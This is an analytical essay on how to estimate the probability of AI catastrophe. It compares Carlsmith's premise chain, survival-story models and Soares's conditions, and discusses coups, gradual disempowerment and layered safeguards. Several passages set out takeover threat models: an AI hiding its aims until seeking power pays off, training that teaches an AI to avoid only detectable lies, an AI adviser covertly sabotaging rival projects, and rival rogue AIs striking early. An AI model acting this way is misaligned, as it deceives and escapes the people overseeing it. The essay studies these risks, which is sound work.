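Carlsmith's chain already includes much of this, because an APS system needs to beat the best humans at only some tasks that bring power. The feasibility branch adds systems that can't plan for themselves or don't understand what power would gain them. People can supply the missing planning and understanding, as a terrorist group could if it had a program that designs pathogens. Sotala also notes that human intelligence is enough to do enormous damage, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

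A catastrophe in this branch might also have no single cause. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event ruins humanity, with "accumulative" ones. In the second kind, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. The paper compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can alter the climate irreversibly.

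Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals attack power grids through networks of hacked household devices. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A healthy society could probably handle any one of these problems, but the danger comes from how they interact. For instance, a government that nobody trusts will find it harder to manage an epidemic. She presents this as a thought experiment and leaves the probabilities for separate work, so it gives us a reason to think r₁ is above zero but no estimate of its value.

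Other catastrophes in this branch are merely late. If APS systems first become affordable in 2075, the rest of Carlsmith's chain can still happen. Suppose, for illustration, that they eventually arrive in 80 per cent of these futures and that his later credences still apply. Those credences multiply to 7.9 per cent, so the postponed risk is:

0.35 × 0.8 × 0.079 ≈ 0.022

That is 2.2 percentage points, which belong in an estimate of the risk over all time but not in one that stops at 2070. The extra decades might also give researchers time to solve the alignment problem, which would reduce the postponed risk.

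In another 13 per cent of futures, people could build APS systems but have no strong incentive to do so, because narrower systems do nearly all the work. The main worry may then be the narrower systems, if together they replace most human workers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. If machines do the work, people lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can use their wealth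 to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to slow down.

None of this requires an AI to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence over the economy's direction, and a harsher one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford to live. They regard even the milder outcome as an enormous loss of human potential. A reader who disagrees would estimate a lower residual risk, because only the harsher outcome would count as a catastrophe.

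*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise treats the gradual loss of control as a separate pathway that nobody intends and that involves many AI systems instead of one. Its flowchart runs from capable AI to widespread use, then to the loss of paid work and to people who can't meet their basic needs. On this model, much of the protection has to come late in the sequence, from how society brings AI into the economy and whether it provides for people who have lost their income. Testing each system before release wouldn't be enough, because this harm could happen even if every system passed.

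### If the systems do what their owners want

In 31.2 per cent of futures, people can build APS systems and have good reason to, but making them safe in practice isn't much harder than making attractive unsafe ones. This branch matters more as the earlier premises come true. If it were certain that people could build these systems and had good reason to, the branch would make up 60 per cent of futures, and each percentage point of residual risk in it would add 0.6 points to the total risk.

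A system that reliably does what its owner wants is unlikely to seize power for itself, but its owner might use it to do so. *AI-enabled coups* warns that a small group could use AI to take power. Today a coup needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse to take part. AI systems that did the same jobs without question would remove that obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes have depended on people, which left those people some influence and eventually brought down regimes that couldn't meet basic human needs. A regime staffed by machines might not have this weakness.

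Even a successful coup might not be an existential catastrophe. If the group controls only one country, or loses power when its leader dies, humanity can recover. The residual risk includes only coups that lead to lasting control over most of the world and leave the future much worse than it could have been. These conditions are hard to meet, although a group with obedient AI might meet more of them than any dictator has.

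Human and AI takeovers can also happen together. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that people attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take over, because they would have to trust their systems with the seizure of power and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems in check. Even if alignment research has shown how to build safe systems, a group acting in secret and in a hurry might not take the trouble to build them.

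Gradual disempowerment also remains possible. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't sufficient to prevent it. Suppose a thousand companies each buy an AI manager that follows instructions perfectly, and each tells it to cut costs. Most of the staff lose their jobs, and any company that refuses loses its customers to cheaper rivals. No owner wanted people to lose all economic power, but none could have prevented it alone.

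Still, aligned systems should lower this risk. People could ask them where the economy is heading, how to share its profits and how to write an agreement that companies would keep. Such advice helps only if someone with enough power wants to follow it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments and companies to face pressure not to.

### If people contain the damage

The damage branch has a probability of 7.3 per cent. In it, misaligned systems are much easier to build than safe ones and look attractive to use, yet their power-seeking causes less than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. This could happen because early accidents frightened people into acting. Carlsmith's precedents for this kind of restraint include the reaction to nuclear accidents and human cloning, which scientists have avoided mainly for ethical reasons. Climate change is a less comforting precedent. Scientists first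 calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote.

Damage could also be low because the systems are waiting. An AI with long-term goals may behave well for years after its release because openly seeking power isn't yet worth the risk of getting caught. Attempts to fix earlier failures can make this harder to see. If developers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. In 2070, it would be hard to tell from the outside whether the problem had been solved or only hidden, and if it had only been hidden, the catastrophe would have been postponed rather than prevented.

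An AI might also gain power without doing much visible damage. Carlsmith notes that it could do so mainly by peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want. In one of Sotala's scenarios, a large company follows an AI adviser on strategy and prospers. The adviser nudges the company towards increasingly questionable ways of gaining power, and writes code that quietly sabotages other people's AI projects, until the company dominates the world. The AI never escapes, because it is already effectively in control. Whether this scenario belongs in the damage branch or in Carlsmith's chain depends on how we put a dollar value on the damage, since he offered a trillion dollars only as an example of a high impact.

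In the disempowerment branch, which holds 8.1 per cent of futures, misaligned AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage, but humanity as a whole doesn't permanently lose power. Some of these futures involve a terrible accident followed by a recovery. In others, people have to share the world with systems they can't remove. Carlsmith imagines an AI with so many copies of itself that deleting them all would mean shutting down the internet. He considers this dire and doubts that it would be stable, because a system that still had long-term goals would keep seeking more power.

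Sotala describes how a disaster of this size could happen without any AI ruling the world. Suppose several misaligned systems exist and each might succeed in a takeover if it prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely another is to move first, so each has a reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success. Society might contain them all, but only after attacks that kill tens or hundreds of millions of people. In the turmoil that follows, governments would find it harder to cooperate and plan ahead, and the next AI project to go wrong could do even more damage. Kasirzadeh also describes how a trillion-dollar accident could bring down an already weakened society. This branch probably has the highest residual risk of the five larger ones.

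That leaves 0.3 per cent for futures in which AI permanently takes power from humanity but the result isn't an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith mentions that the AI systems might have good values, or might be conscious and live happily. A war between AI systems could still ruin such a future, and humans would have no power to stop it. But even if every such future were ruined, that would add only 0.3 percentage points.

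The table below gives each branch its own residual risk. These figures are invented and refer to catastrophes before 2070.

| Step that fails first | Size of branch | Residual risk | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 35% | 3% | 1.1 |
| Incentives | 13% | 5% | 0.7 |
| Alignment | 31.2% | 8% | 2.5 |
| Damage | 7.3% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Disempowerment | 8.1% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe | 0.3% | 10% | 0.03 |
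| All branches | 94.9% | 7.4% on average | 7.0 |

Adding the 5.1 per cent from the chain itself gives a total of about 12 per cent. The alignment branch contributes the most because it contains almost four times as many futures as the disempowerment branch, although its residual risk is less than a third as high.

### How much relief should a failed step bring?

Carlsmith wrote that if he learned that one or more of his premises were false, he would feel far less worried, "at least for the next half-century". This reaction makes sense only if he thinks the residual risks are low. Under the formula, if they were all 1 per cent, learning that a premise was false would cut the risk from 6.1 to 1 per cent. If they were all 20 per cent, it would cut the risk only from 24 to 20 per cent. Low residual risks also fit the small amount he would add to his total.

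But he was writing about AI that seeks power. Someone who agrees with him about that danger, but also fears coups and the gradual loss of human influence, should be less relieved than he would be to hear that alignment is easy. A person who fears only coups and the loss of influence might not be relieved at all.

The risk that remains after a premise fails also depends on how many premises came true first. In the illustration above, the risk starts at 12 per cent. If the first four premises come true, it rises to 53 per cent, because humanity is then living through enormous damage from AI and may be about to lose power. If the fifth premise then fails, the risk falls to 25 per cent, so people would be right to feel relieved, though the risk would still be about twice what it was at the start.

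Some forecasters accept that the product is a lower bound but think the true figure is only slightly higher, because few stories of an AI takeover avoid Carlsmith's steps. If 90 per cent of the takeover risk comes from scenarios where all six premises hold, the full risk is 5.7 per cent instead of 5.1. This argument is a good reply to anyone who expects many hidden routes to an AI takeover, but it is much weaker when applied to coups and gradual disempowerment, where the AI systems may have no unintended goals.

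Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of those routes in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe societies that slide towards disaster with hardly any opposition. In his view, their models include only feedback that worsens the slide and leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political conflict and changes of attitude. He points out that people act on what they believe is happening. A bank can fail because its customers think it will, and a society that expects AI to take away its influence may react long before that happens.

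This criticism has some force, because people who are about to lose their livelihoods usually fight back. But it slightly overstates what the two papers leave out. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and describes citizens who resist surveillance and get more of it in response. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that they might fail because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. They all consider resistance and expect it to be too weak. The disagreement is about how strong it would be. Historical comparisons can't settle that, because in every past conflict over technology the economy still needed most people to work.

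Jedlička's argument also doesn't make the future safe. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, and such conflict might do lasting damage. He mainly shows that the two scenarios are unlikely to unfold exactly as written, which is true of almost any detailed scenario. The remaining risk covers every gradual catastrophe, including versions nobody has described. Sotala makes the same point about the standard story of an escaped superintelligence. Critics rightly find that story too specific, and people who concentrate on it are more likely to miss the alternatives.

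However, a list of alternatives isn't evidence that any of them is likely. Sotala builds his scenarios by combining options from a table, such as one AI or several, and escape or voluntary release. Anyone could quickly generate dozens of scenarios this way, but we would learn nothing about the total risk until someone had argued that particular scenarios were plausible on their own.

The routes also overlap, and we must count each future only once. Suppose that in the alignment branch a permanent coup has a probability of 4 per cent and gradual disempowerment 5 per cent, with a 1 per cent probability of both. The residual risk is 8 per cent:

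0.04 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.08

The overlap could easily be larger, because both routes depend on AI replacing human workers. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour is easier to seize and has less reason to serve them. If the probability of both routes occurring were 3 per cent, the residual risk would fall to 6 per cent.

The branches can also overlap with the chain. If the leaders of a coup lose control of misaligned systems and all six of Carlsmith's premises come true, his 5.1 per cent estimate already includes that future. Adding the full probability of a coup to his estimate would count that future twice.

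Finally, each route outside the chain also has several steps. A permanent coup in the alignment branch requires AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials, a group that controls enough of it and wants to use it this way, a failure by everyone else to stop them, and a regime that lasts. Invented probabilities of 50, 30, 40 and 67 per cent for these steps, each conditional on the ones before, multiply to the 4 per cent used above. Raising each by ten percentage points would more than double the result, to about 9.2 per cent. The residual risks therefore depend heavily on guesswork, as does the estimate they are meant to correct.

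## Is one successful safeguard enough?

Carlsmith's model lists what has to go wrong before AI causes a catastrophe. Other models list what could prevent one, and assume that disaster happens only if everything on the list fails. A single success is then enough to save humanity. Let g₁ to gₙ be the chances that the safeguards succeed, each on the assumption that all the earlier ones have failed. Then:

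P(disaster) = (1 − g₁) × (1 − g₂) × … × (1 − gₙ)

This applies the chain rule, treating each safeguard's failure as a step. Every extra safeguard lowers the calculated probability, so a long list can make disaster look unlikely. Before trusting that number, we need to know whether one successful safeguard is enough to end the danger and whether the safeguards tend to fail together.

### Four survival stories

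Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways for each to be false:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival.
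- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some of these systems would destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Cappelen and colleagues start from survival partly to shift the burden of proof. A sceptic can dismiss any account of disaster as speculative, but anyone who expects humanity to survive relies on at least one survival story, which may be just as speculative. Cappelen and colleagues also look a few thousand years ahead, which makes every survival story harder to sustain.

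A technical plateau might happen because intelligence isn't a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing, or because larger versions of today's models never learn to plan. But Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI could speed up its own improvement once it reached roughly human ability. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems could cause disaster if they ran much of the economy and controlled many weapons. Doubts about today's methods also concern only the next few decades, while the plateau would have to last for millennia.

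A ban would require governments to agree that AI is dangerous enough to justify giving up its benefits, and then to trust each other to stop. Each developer gains by continuing, while everyone shares the risk. An accident might change minds, but small ones are unlikely to persuade anyone, and ones large enough to persuade everyone are less likely to happen. People would also have to blame the AI and believe that engineers couldn't fix the fault. The Hindenburg disaster did end the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. No accident in the paper's examples has held back a technology for anything like a thousand years.

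Humanity could survive an unaligned AI as long as the AI had no reason to destroy us. It might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave for space. However, almost any AI needs energy and computers that people also want, and it may resist attempts to control it. An indifferent AI is also of little use to the company that built it, so if a laboratory's systems left, its engineers would build others that stayed.

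Rory Svarc objects that conflict needn't end in destruction, since countries have conflicting goals and rarely destroy each other. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that countries deter each other because their powers are comparable, and that humans might have no way to deter a far more powerful AI. They add that the obstacles they describe lower the probability of alignment but don't prove that it will fail.

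Oversight has to work against AI that would destroy us if it could, and every method depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch. Small risks add up over thousands of years, and AI may gain new abilities that old safety methods can't handle. AI could help improve those methods, but safety might still lag for a while, and one such period could be enough to destroy us. Success also tempts developers, who are likely to build something more powerful if they feel safe.

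### From four stories to a probability

Cappelen and colleagues show what several imaginary forecasters would conclude. Each chance in the table assumes that the stories to its left have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
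| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's (99.99 against 34.4 per cent), but the paper mistakenly says it is 6,561 times higher. Someone who gives each story between 5 and 25 per cent should put the risk between roughly 32 per cent (0.75⁴) and 81 per cent. The paper gives the lower figure as 24 per cent, which is the result for five stories instead of four.

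Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". If someone gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity, they must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75 per cent chance to keep the risk to 5 per cent, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Whether that much confidence is justified depends on how serious the obstacles are.

The moderate optimist's result also depends on how many survival stories are listed. In a critique of the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that many superhuman AI systems might exist at once, with the aligned ones restraining the rest. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a fifth survival story. If the moderate optimist gives it 50 per cent as well, the risk falls from 6.25 to 3.1 per cent, below the proposed minimum. Answering 50 per cent by default therefore lowers this estimate, just as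 it lowers one built like Carlsmith's. A forecaster can avoid this by asking how much the new story adds once oversight has already failed.

Dung also argued that a list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk, because humanity might survive in a way that isn't on the list, whereas premises like Carlsmith's give a lower bound. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but think they have covered most of the plausible ways to survive. They compare this to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party. Once we have considered illness, a better party and a babysitter who cancels, we have probably covered most of the reasons to stay away.

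We can't assume the true risk lies between the two kinds of estimate, because Carlsmith's stops at 2070 and this one covers thousands of years. The upper bound also holds only if every story on the list ends in survival. If a ban collapses after fifty years and disaster follows, the model has wrongly counted that outcome as survival.

### Adelstein's five exits

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed the book and listed five ways humanity could avoid this. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed the list with Adelstein before publishing a reply, and the wording below reflects what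 Adelstein told him.

| Exit | Chance, if the earlier exits fail | Share of futures that leave here | Share still in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could plausibly seize power | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes such AI safe enough | 70% | 63% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods, and developers use them | 70% | 18.9% | 8.1% |
| People catch AI behaving dangerously, shut it down and ban it | 60% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
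| AI proves unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.6% | 2.6% |

Adelstein's final estimate is a 2.6 per cent chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. He calls himself an optimist compared with others who have studied the subject, but he still considers a risk this large insane and wants the world to do much more about it.

The total risk is most sensitive to the exits that look most reliable. Lowering either of the 70 per cent figures to 60 raises the risk by a third, because that exit's chance of failure rises from 30 to 40 per cent. Lowering the first exit from 10 per cent to zero raises the risk by only a ninth.

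Adelstein denied that he had committed the multiple-stage fallacy. Each of his probabilities is conditional on the earlier ways of avoiding doom having failed. He argued that even if AI is misaligned and gives no early warning, our deaths seem far from guaranteed. He contrasted this with Trump's nomination, where success in the first stages made success in the rest very likely. He also noted that people can make the opposite error, the conjunction fallacy.

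### Harms's objections

Harms accepts that reasoning in stages can be useful, but thinks that calling probabilities conditional doesn't guarantee that they are. His best example concerns the two alignment exits. The third exit assumes that ordinary training has already failed to make AI safe. Yet Adelstein's reasons for hope there include directing the AI's drives through reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training it in many environments. If these methods had been enough, humanity would have taken the second exit. Merging the two exits would give a single 91 per cent chance of alignment, which Adelstein would then have to defend as a whole.

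Some of Adelstein's other reasons, such as reading the AI's written reasoning or testing it in fake situations, are ways of noticing misalignment. Harms replies that noticing misalignment doesn't repair it. Noticing it may persuade people to stop, but Adelstein counts stopping under other exits. If the failure of ordinary training lowered the probability of the third exit from 70 to 40 per cent, a figure invented for illustration, the total risk would double to 5.2 per cent.

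Harms also doubted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between a model's answers guide its training, would play much part in building a superintelligence. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the LessWrong version of his reply, pointed out that Adelstein had used the term for current methods in general. Harms conceded that much of his section on the second exit might fail as a result. But this reading makes the double counting worse, because including more methods in "ordinary training" leaves fewer to give hope after it fails.

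Harms's argument against the fourth exit, the shutdown, is less convincing. He lists five things that must go right: the AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, they have to unite against it, they have to win, and they have to ban the technology more or less permanently. Adelstein had noted that five steps with an 80 per cent chance each all happen only about a third of the time. Harms applies this to the shutdown, to which Adelstein gave a 60 per cent chance. Lowering that chance to 33 per cent would raise the total risk to 4.4 per cent.

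But those five conditions aren't independent. If people have noticed the danger and united, their chance of winning is probably much higher than it looked at the start. Giving each condition 80 per cent repeats the mistake that Harms criticises elsewhere. The ban may not need to be permanent either, because in the version of this exit that Adelstein approved, it only has to slow development until researchers solve alignment.

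There is still good reason to doubt the 60 per cent figure. Adelstein suggested that an AI committing a murder, or running a criminal enterprise for a long time, might prompt a shutdown, and he cited the closure of nuclear plants after Chernobyl. But Harms pointed out that many countries kept their plants running, and some are building more.

The fifth exit shows how hard it is to remember everything that has already gone wrong. Adelstein suggests that an AI might need experiments it couldn't hide, or that no cheap technology could kill everyone. Harms replies that by this stage a superintelligence exists and people have failed to recognise the danger or act on it, so the AI could run its experiments in the open and pay for expensive weapons. He adds that it might not need weapons, since it could outcompete people economically or persuade them to hand over control.

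Harms would replace the five exits with two questions. The first is whether humanity will refrain from building superintelligence, perhaps after a warning. The second is whether things will be fine anyway if humanity builds it. The book's thesis concerns only the second question, so the possibility of a ban doesn't count against it. If we remove the two exits that depend on not building AI or shutting it down, Adelstein's other figures give a risk of 7.2 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8). That is above the 5 per cent that Harms considers the lowest estimate an informed person could hold, but still far below Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate.

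### When does an exit count as survival?

We can treat a successful safeguard as the end of the danger only if it lasts, covers every actor who could cause the disaster, and doesn't open another route to one.

Harms gives an example that bears on how long an exit has to last. Suppose that humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years, and that someone gives each year a 99 per cent chance of survival. The chance of disaster over the century is:

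1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An arrangement that looks very safe from one year to the next can therefore have a more than even chance of failing within a lifetime or two. To keep the total risk to 5 per cent, the yearly risk has to average about 1 in 2,000 over a century, or about 1 in 20,000 over a thousand years. This is why Cappelen and colleagues set such a high standard for oversight.

Harms meant the example as a warning against casual numbers. Adelstein had said that much uncertainty remains if we take "the outside view" on each step, judging it by general experience instead of its details. Harms imagines someone who knows nothing about 2093 and picks 99 per cent because it sounds reasonable. But anyone alive in 2093 would have lived with superintelligence for decades, which is evidence that the arrangement works. If the yearly risk is instead 1 per cent for the first ten years and then halves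 every decade, the risk over the century is about 18 per cent, and another nine hundred years hardly change it.

A lasting exit can therefore carry some risk every year, provided that the yearly risks shrink fast enough for their total to stay small. If AI keeps gaining abilities that old safety methods can't handle, the yearly risk might rise. A temporary exit can also be enough if another exit replaces it before it fails. For example, a thirty-year ban saves humanity if researchers solve alignment within twenty years and developers use the solution.

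It matters how many developers a safeguard covers, because one reckless developer could undo everyone else's care. New Jersey still bars drivers from pumping their own petrol, under a law that Cappelen and colleagues trace to worries about automation, but the law doesn't apply in other states. Similarly, if Europe banned advanced AI, the United States and China could continue, and their faster economic growth would tempt Europe to lift its ban.

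The alignment exits have the same problem. Developers may leave safe methods unused if those methods make AI slower or more expensive. Harms warns that even if nearly all superintelligent systems are aligned, a single rogue with a sufficiently terrible weapon might take everything. Suppose there are a thousand systems, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being aligned. If the chances are independent, the chance that all thousand are aligned is only about 37 per cent. If the systems share the same training, however, they may all be safe or unsafe together, and that chance could be close to 99.9 per cent.

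One rogue AI system isn't fatal if the other systems can restrain it, as in Dung's survival story. Cappelen and colleagues compare a world with one superintelligence to a world with many. In an invented example, a single system has a 60 per cent chance of being aligned, so humanity has a 60 per cent chance of surviving. With many systems, 60 per cent are aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, humanity survives and the aligned systems control about 60 per cent of the resources. The advantage of having many systems could disappear if they fight, if destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, or if making AI safe also makes it weaker.

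Finally, a future that avoids one danger can still end in another. Adelstein separately estimates an 8 per cent chance that people will use AI to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, so his total risk could be as high as 10.6 per cent. His two alignment exits cover 82 per cent of futures. If all of the misuse happens in those futures, about a tenth of them end in disaster even though the AI does what its owners want. Harms adds gradual disempowerment and dangers that nobody has thought of, which are also among the risks that remain when one step of Carlsmith's chain fails.

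A warning could have the same effect. Harms thinks that after an attack with an AI-designed bioweapon, governments would be more likely to close civilian projects and spend heavily on their own, racing each other for military supremacy. On a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, this might look like a shutdown, but the most dangerous work would continue in secret.

As with Carlsmith's estimate, a small residual risk can add more than the original figure. If 5 per cent of the futures Adelstein counts as safe later end in disaster, that adds 4.9 percentage points to his estimate of 2.6 per cent.

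### Layers with a shared weakness

Cappelen and colleagues compare their four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from accident prevention. Each slice stops some dangers but has holes. A disaster gets through only when the holes line up, so several imperfect slices can give good protection if their holes are in different places.

As an invented example, suppose each of four layers fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose that in 5 per cent of futures governments and companies are so reckless that every layer fails, and that in the other futures each layer fails independently about 5.3 per cent of the time. Each layer still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is now just over 5 per cent, or about 500 times higher.

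As with the high and low worlds, each failure is evidence about which kind of future we are in. If the first layer fails, the second has only a 47 per cent chance of working, and if both fail, the third has only a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who uses 90 per cent for every layer in the formula therefore badly underestimates the risk.

A fifth layer would cut the risk tenfold if the layers failed independently, but it would hardly help if it had the same weakness as the others. Halving the chance of recklessness would nearly halve the risk. Shared training improved the odds of survival when all thousand AI systems had to be safe, but shared weaknesses reduce those odds when only one layer has to work.

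Cappelen and colleagues describe the obstacles to their four stories as structurally independent, but later acknowledge that those facing alignment and oversight overlap. Both depend on fallible methods that have to work almost perfectly, and both become harder if AI systems and humans are in conflict. Competition between developers links three of the stories, because it makes a ban harder to agree on, discourages companies from settling for AI that is safe but less useful, and pushes them to build systems that are harder to control. A technical plateau is the most independent of the four, because natural limits don't depend on how sensibly people behave.

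Layers can also interfere with each other, because successful oversight can prevent an accident that might have led to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research, and by 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the technology and destroys humanity. They suggest that safety researchers should prepare to use accidents and near misses to build support for a ban, though they don't propose causing any. They also accept that preventing a particular accident may barely change the chance of a ban, while it certainly spares the victims.

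Oversight might weaken alignment too, because an AI that was otherwise indifferent to humans could have a reason to fight them if they kept trying to control it or switch it off. Cappelen and colleagues suggest treating such systems as partners and giving them rights, which might make peace more likely. But an AI with more freedom would be harder to stop if people had misjudged its goals.

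## Do good outcomes also need many things to go right?

*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), which Soares posted to the EA Forum under the name So8res, lists things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Each item makes survival look less likely, whereas adding safeguards to a list has the opposite effect. People had told Soares that catastrophe seemed to depend on many unlikely things happening, and they couldn't see why he was so confident of it. He thinks most possible futures end in ruin and that avoiding it is the hard part. He puts the chance of ruin in "our lifetimes" at more than 90 per cent, counting only ruin from misaligned AI.

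### Soares's list

Soares groups his conditions under three headings. The state of the world has to allow somebody to use AI well, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisation that builds the AI has to behave sensibly.

A good outcome depends partly on the state of the world. There has to be some way of using an early AGI to stop anyone else from destroying the world, and a leading organisation has to know about it and accept it. That organisation needs enough time to build, align and use its system. Soares thinks this very likely means that it is several years ahead of everyone else, or that its rivals are all cautious and avoid pressuring each other. Governments also have to avoid intervening clumsily and stopping the people who could have helped.

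On the technical side, alignment researchers need a central role in building the AGI. They have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and their work has to be productive. Unless they have a very long time, the problems must also be ones that many people can work on in parallel or that take few sequential steps. The researchers have to do much of the work before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off on using misaligned AGI until they finish.

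Within the organisation, the people who first get AGI must care about alignment in the right way. Soares's example of the wrong way is a team that wants to raise the AI with kindness because they think it would hate us for forcing our values on it. Managers must tell real solutions from fake ones, under great pressure and while their experts disagree. Staff must notice warning signs, and may need a lot of influence before anyone listens. The team must not break up in a way that spreads the technology, and must not leak the technology or the earlier insights that gave it a lead. A long lead could allow three years for alignment work instead of six months.

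That makes fifteen conditions, and Soares gives no probability for any of them. If they were independent and each had an 85 per cent chance of being met, the chance of survival would be 9 per cent and the chance of ruin 91 per cent. He doesn't make this calculation, and he calls the list a toy model.

He also names several ways in which the list overstates the difficulty. Some conditions can stand in for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team or a lack of international cooperation. As an invented example, suppose the three headings each have an independent 50 per cent chance, so that all three hold 12.5 per cent of the time. If half of the technical successes are so good that the organisation's conduct no longer matters, survival rises to about 19 per cent:

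0.5 × (0.25 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 0.19

Humanity might also avoid the problem altogether, for instance by developing whole brain emulation before AGI. Soares says this possibility limits how far a list like his can lower the estimated chance of survival, though he is pessimistic about the alternatives he knows of. He leaves misuse off the list because he thinks a world that met all his conditions would probably handle it too.

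### The floor under survival

Soares had accused Carlsmith of the multiple-stage fallacy, and in his post he raises the same objection to his own argument. He agrees that his conditions depend on each other, mainly through humanity's general competence. A civilisation that solves one of these problems is more likely to solve the others.

To see how much this matters, suppose there are three conditions and a 10 per cent chance that the world is competent. A competent world has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each condition, and a less competent one has a 25 per cent chance. Within each kind of world the conditions are independent. All these numbers are invented. The probability of survival is:

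0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.051 + 0.014 ≈ 0.065

Each condition alone has a 30.5 per cent chance of being met. Cubing that figure, as if the three were independent, gives 2.8 per cent, less than half the true answer of 6.5 per cent. Only a tenth of the worlds are competent, but if humanity survives in this example, there is a 78 per cent chance that the world was competent.

Soares concludes that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. That holds only if competence is general enough for a competent world to solve nearly all the problems, however many there are, which may be what Soares means by the word. If a competent world instead had the same 80 per cent chance of meeting each of fifteen conditions, it would meet them all only 3.5 per cent of the time, and the overall chance of survival would fall to about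 0.35 per cent.

If Soares is right about that, the argument depends mostly on how likely a competent world is. In the example with three conditions, the probability of ruin stays above 90 per cent only while the probability of a competent world is below 17 per cent. Soares says his confidence would collapse if humanity were about to become much more competent about AGI than it appears to be about everything else.

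He doubts that it will. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he says, the US federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought and warned citizens not to use such equipment. He also thinks people see the failures in their own field but assume another field has things under control. In his account, engineers know that the technical work is in a bad state but trust the policy experts, who in turn trust the engineers. But the evidence from the pandemic is more mixed than he suggests, because the same government paid for vaccines that reached the public within a year. If a civilisation can handle one part of a crisis very badly and another very well, competence links the conditions less tightly than in the example.

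### Does a rogue AI always win?

The list covers what people must do to get a safe AI, but not what happens if they fail. In a comment on the post, titotal objected that Soares assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. Titotal also pointed out that an AI could do things we don't want without causing our extinction.

Soares's estimate depends on this premise being very likely. In the example above, at least one condition fails 93.5 per cent of the time. If failure led to ruin half the time, the risk of ruin would be 47 per cent. For the risk to exceed 90 per cent, failure would have to lead to ruin more than 96 per cent of the time. The risk could not exceed the chance that failure leads to ruin, even if humanity were certain to fail.

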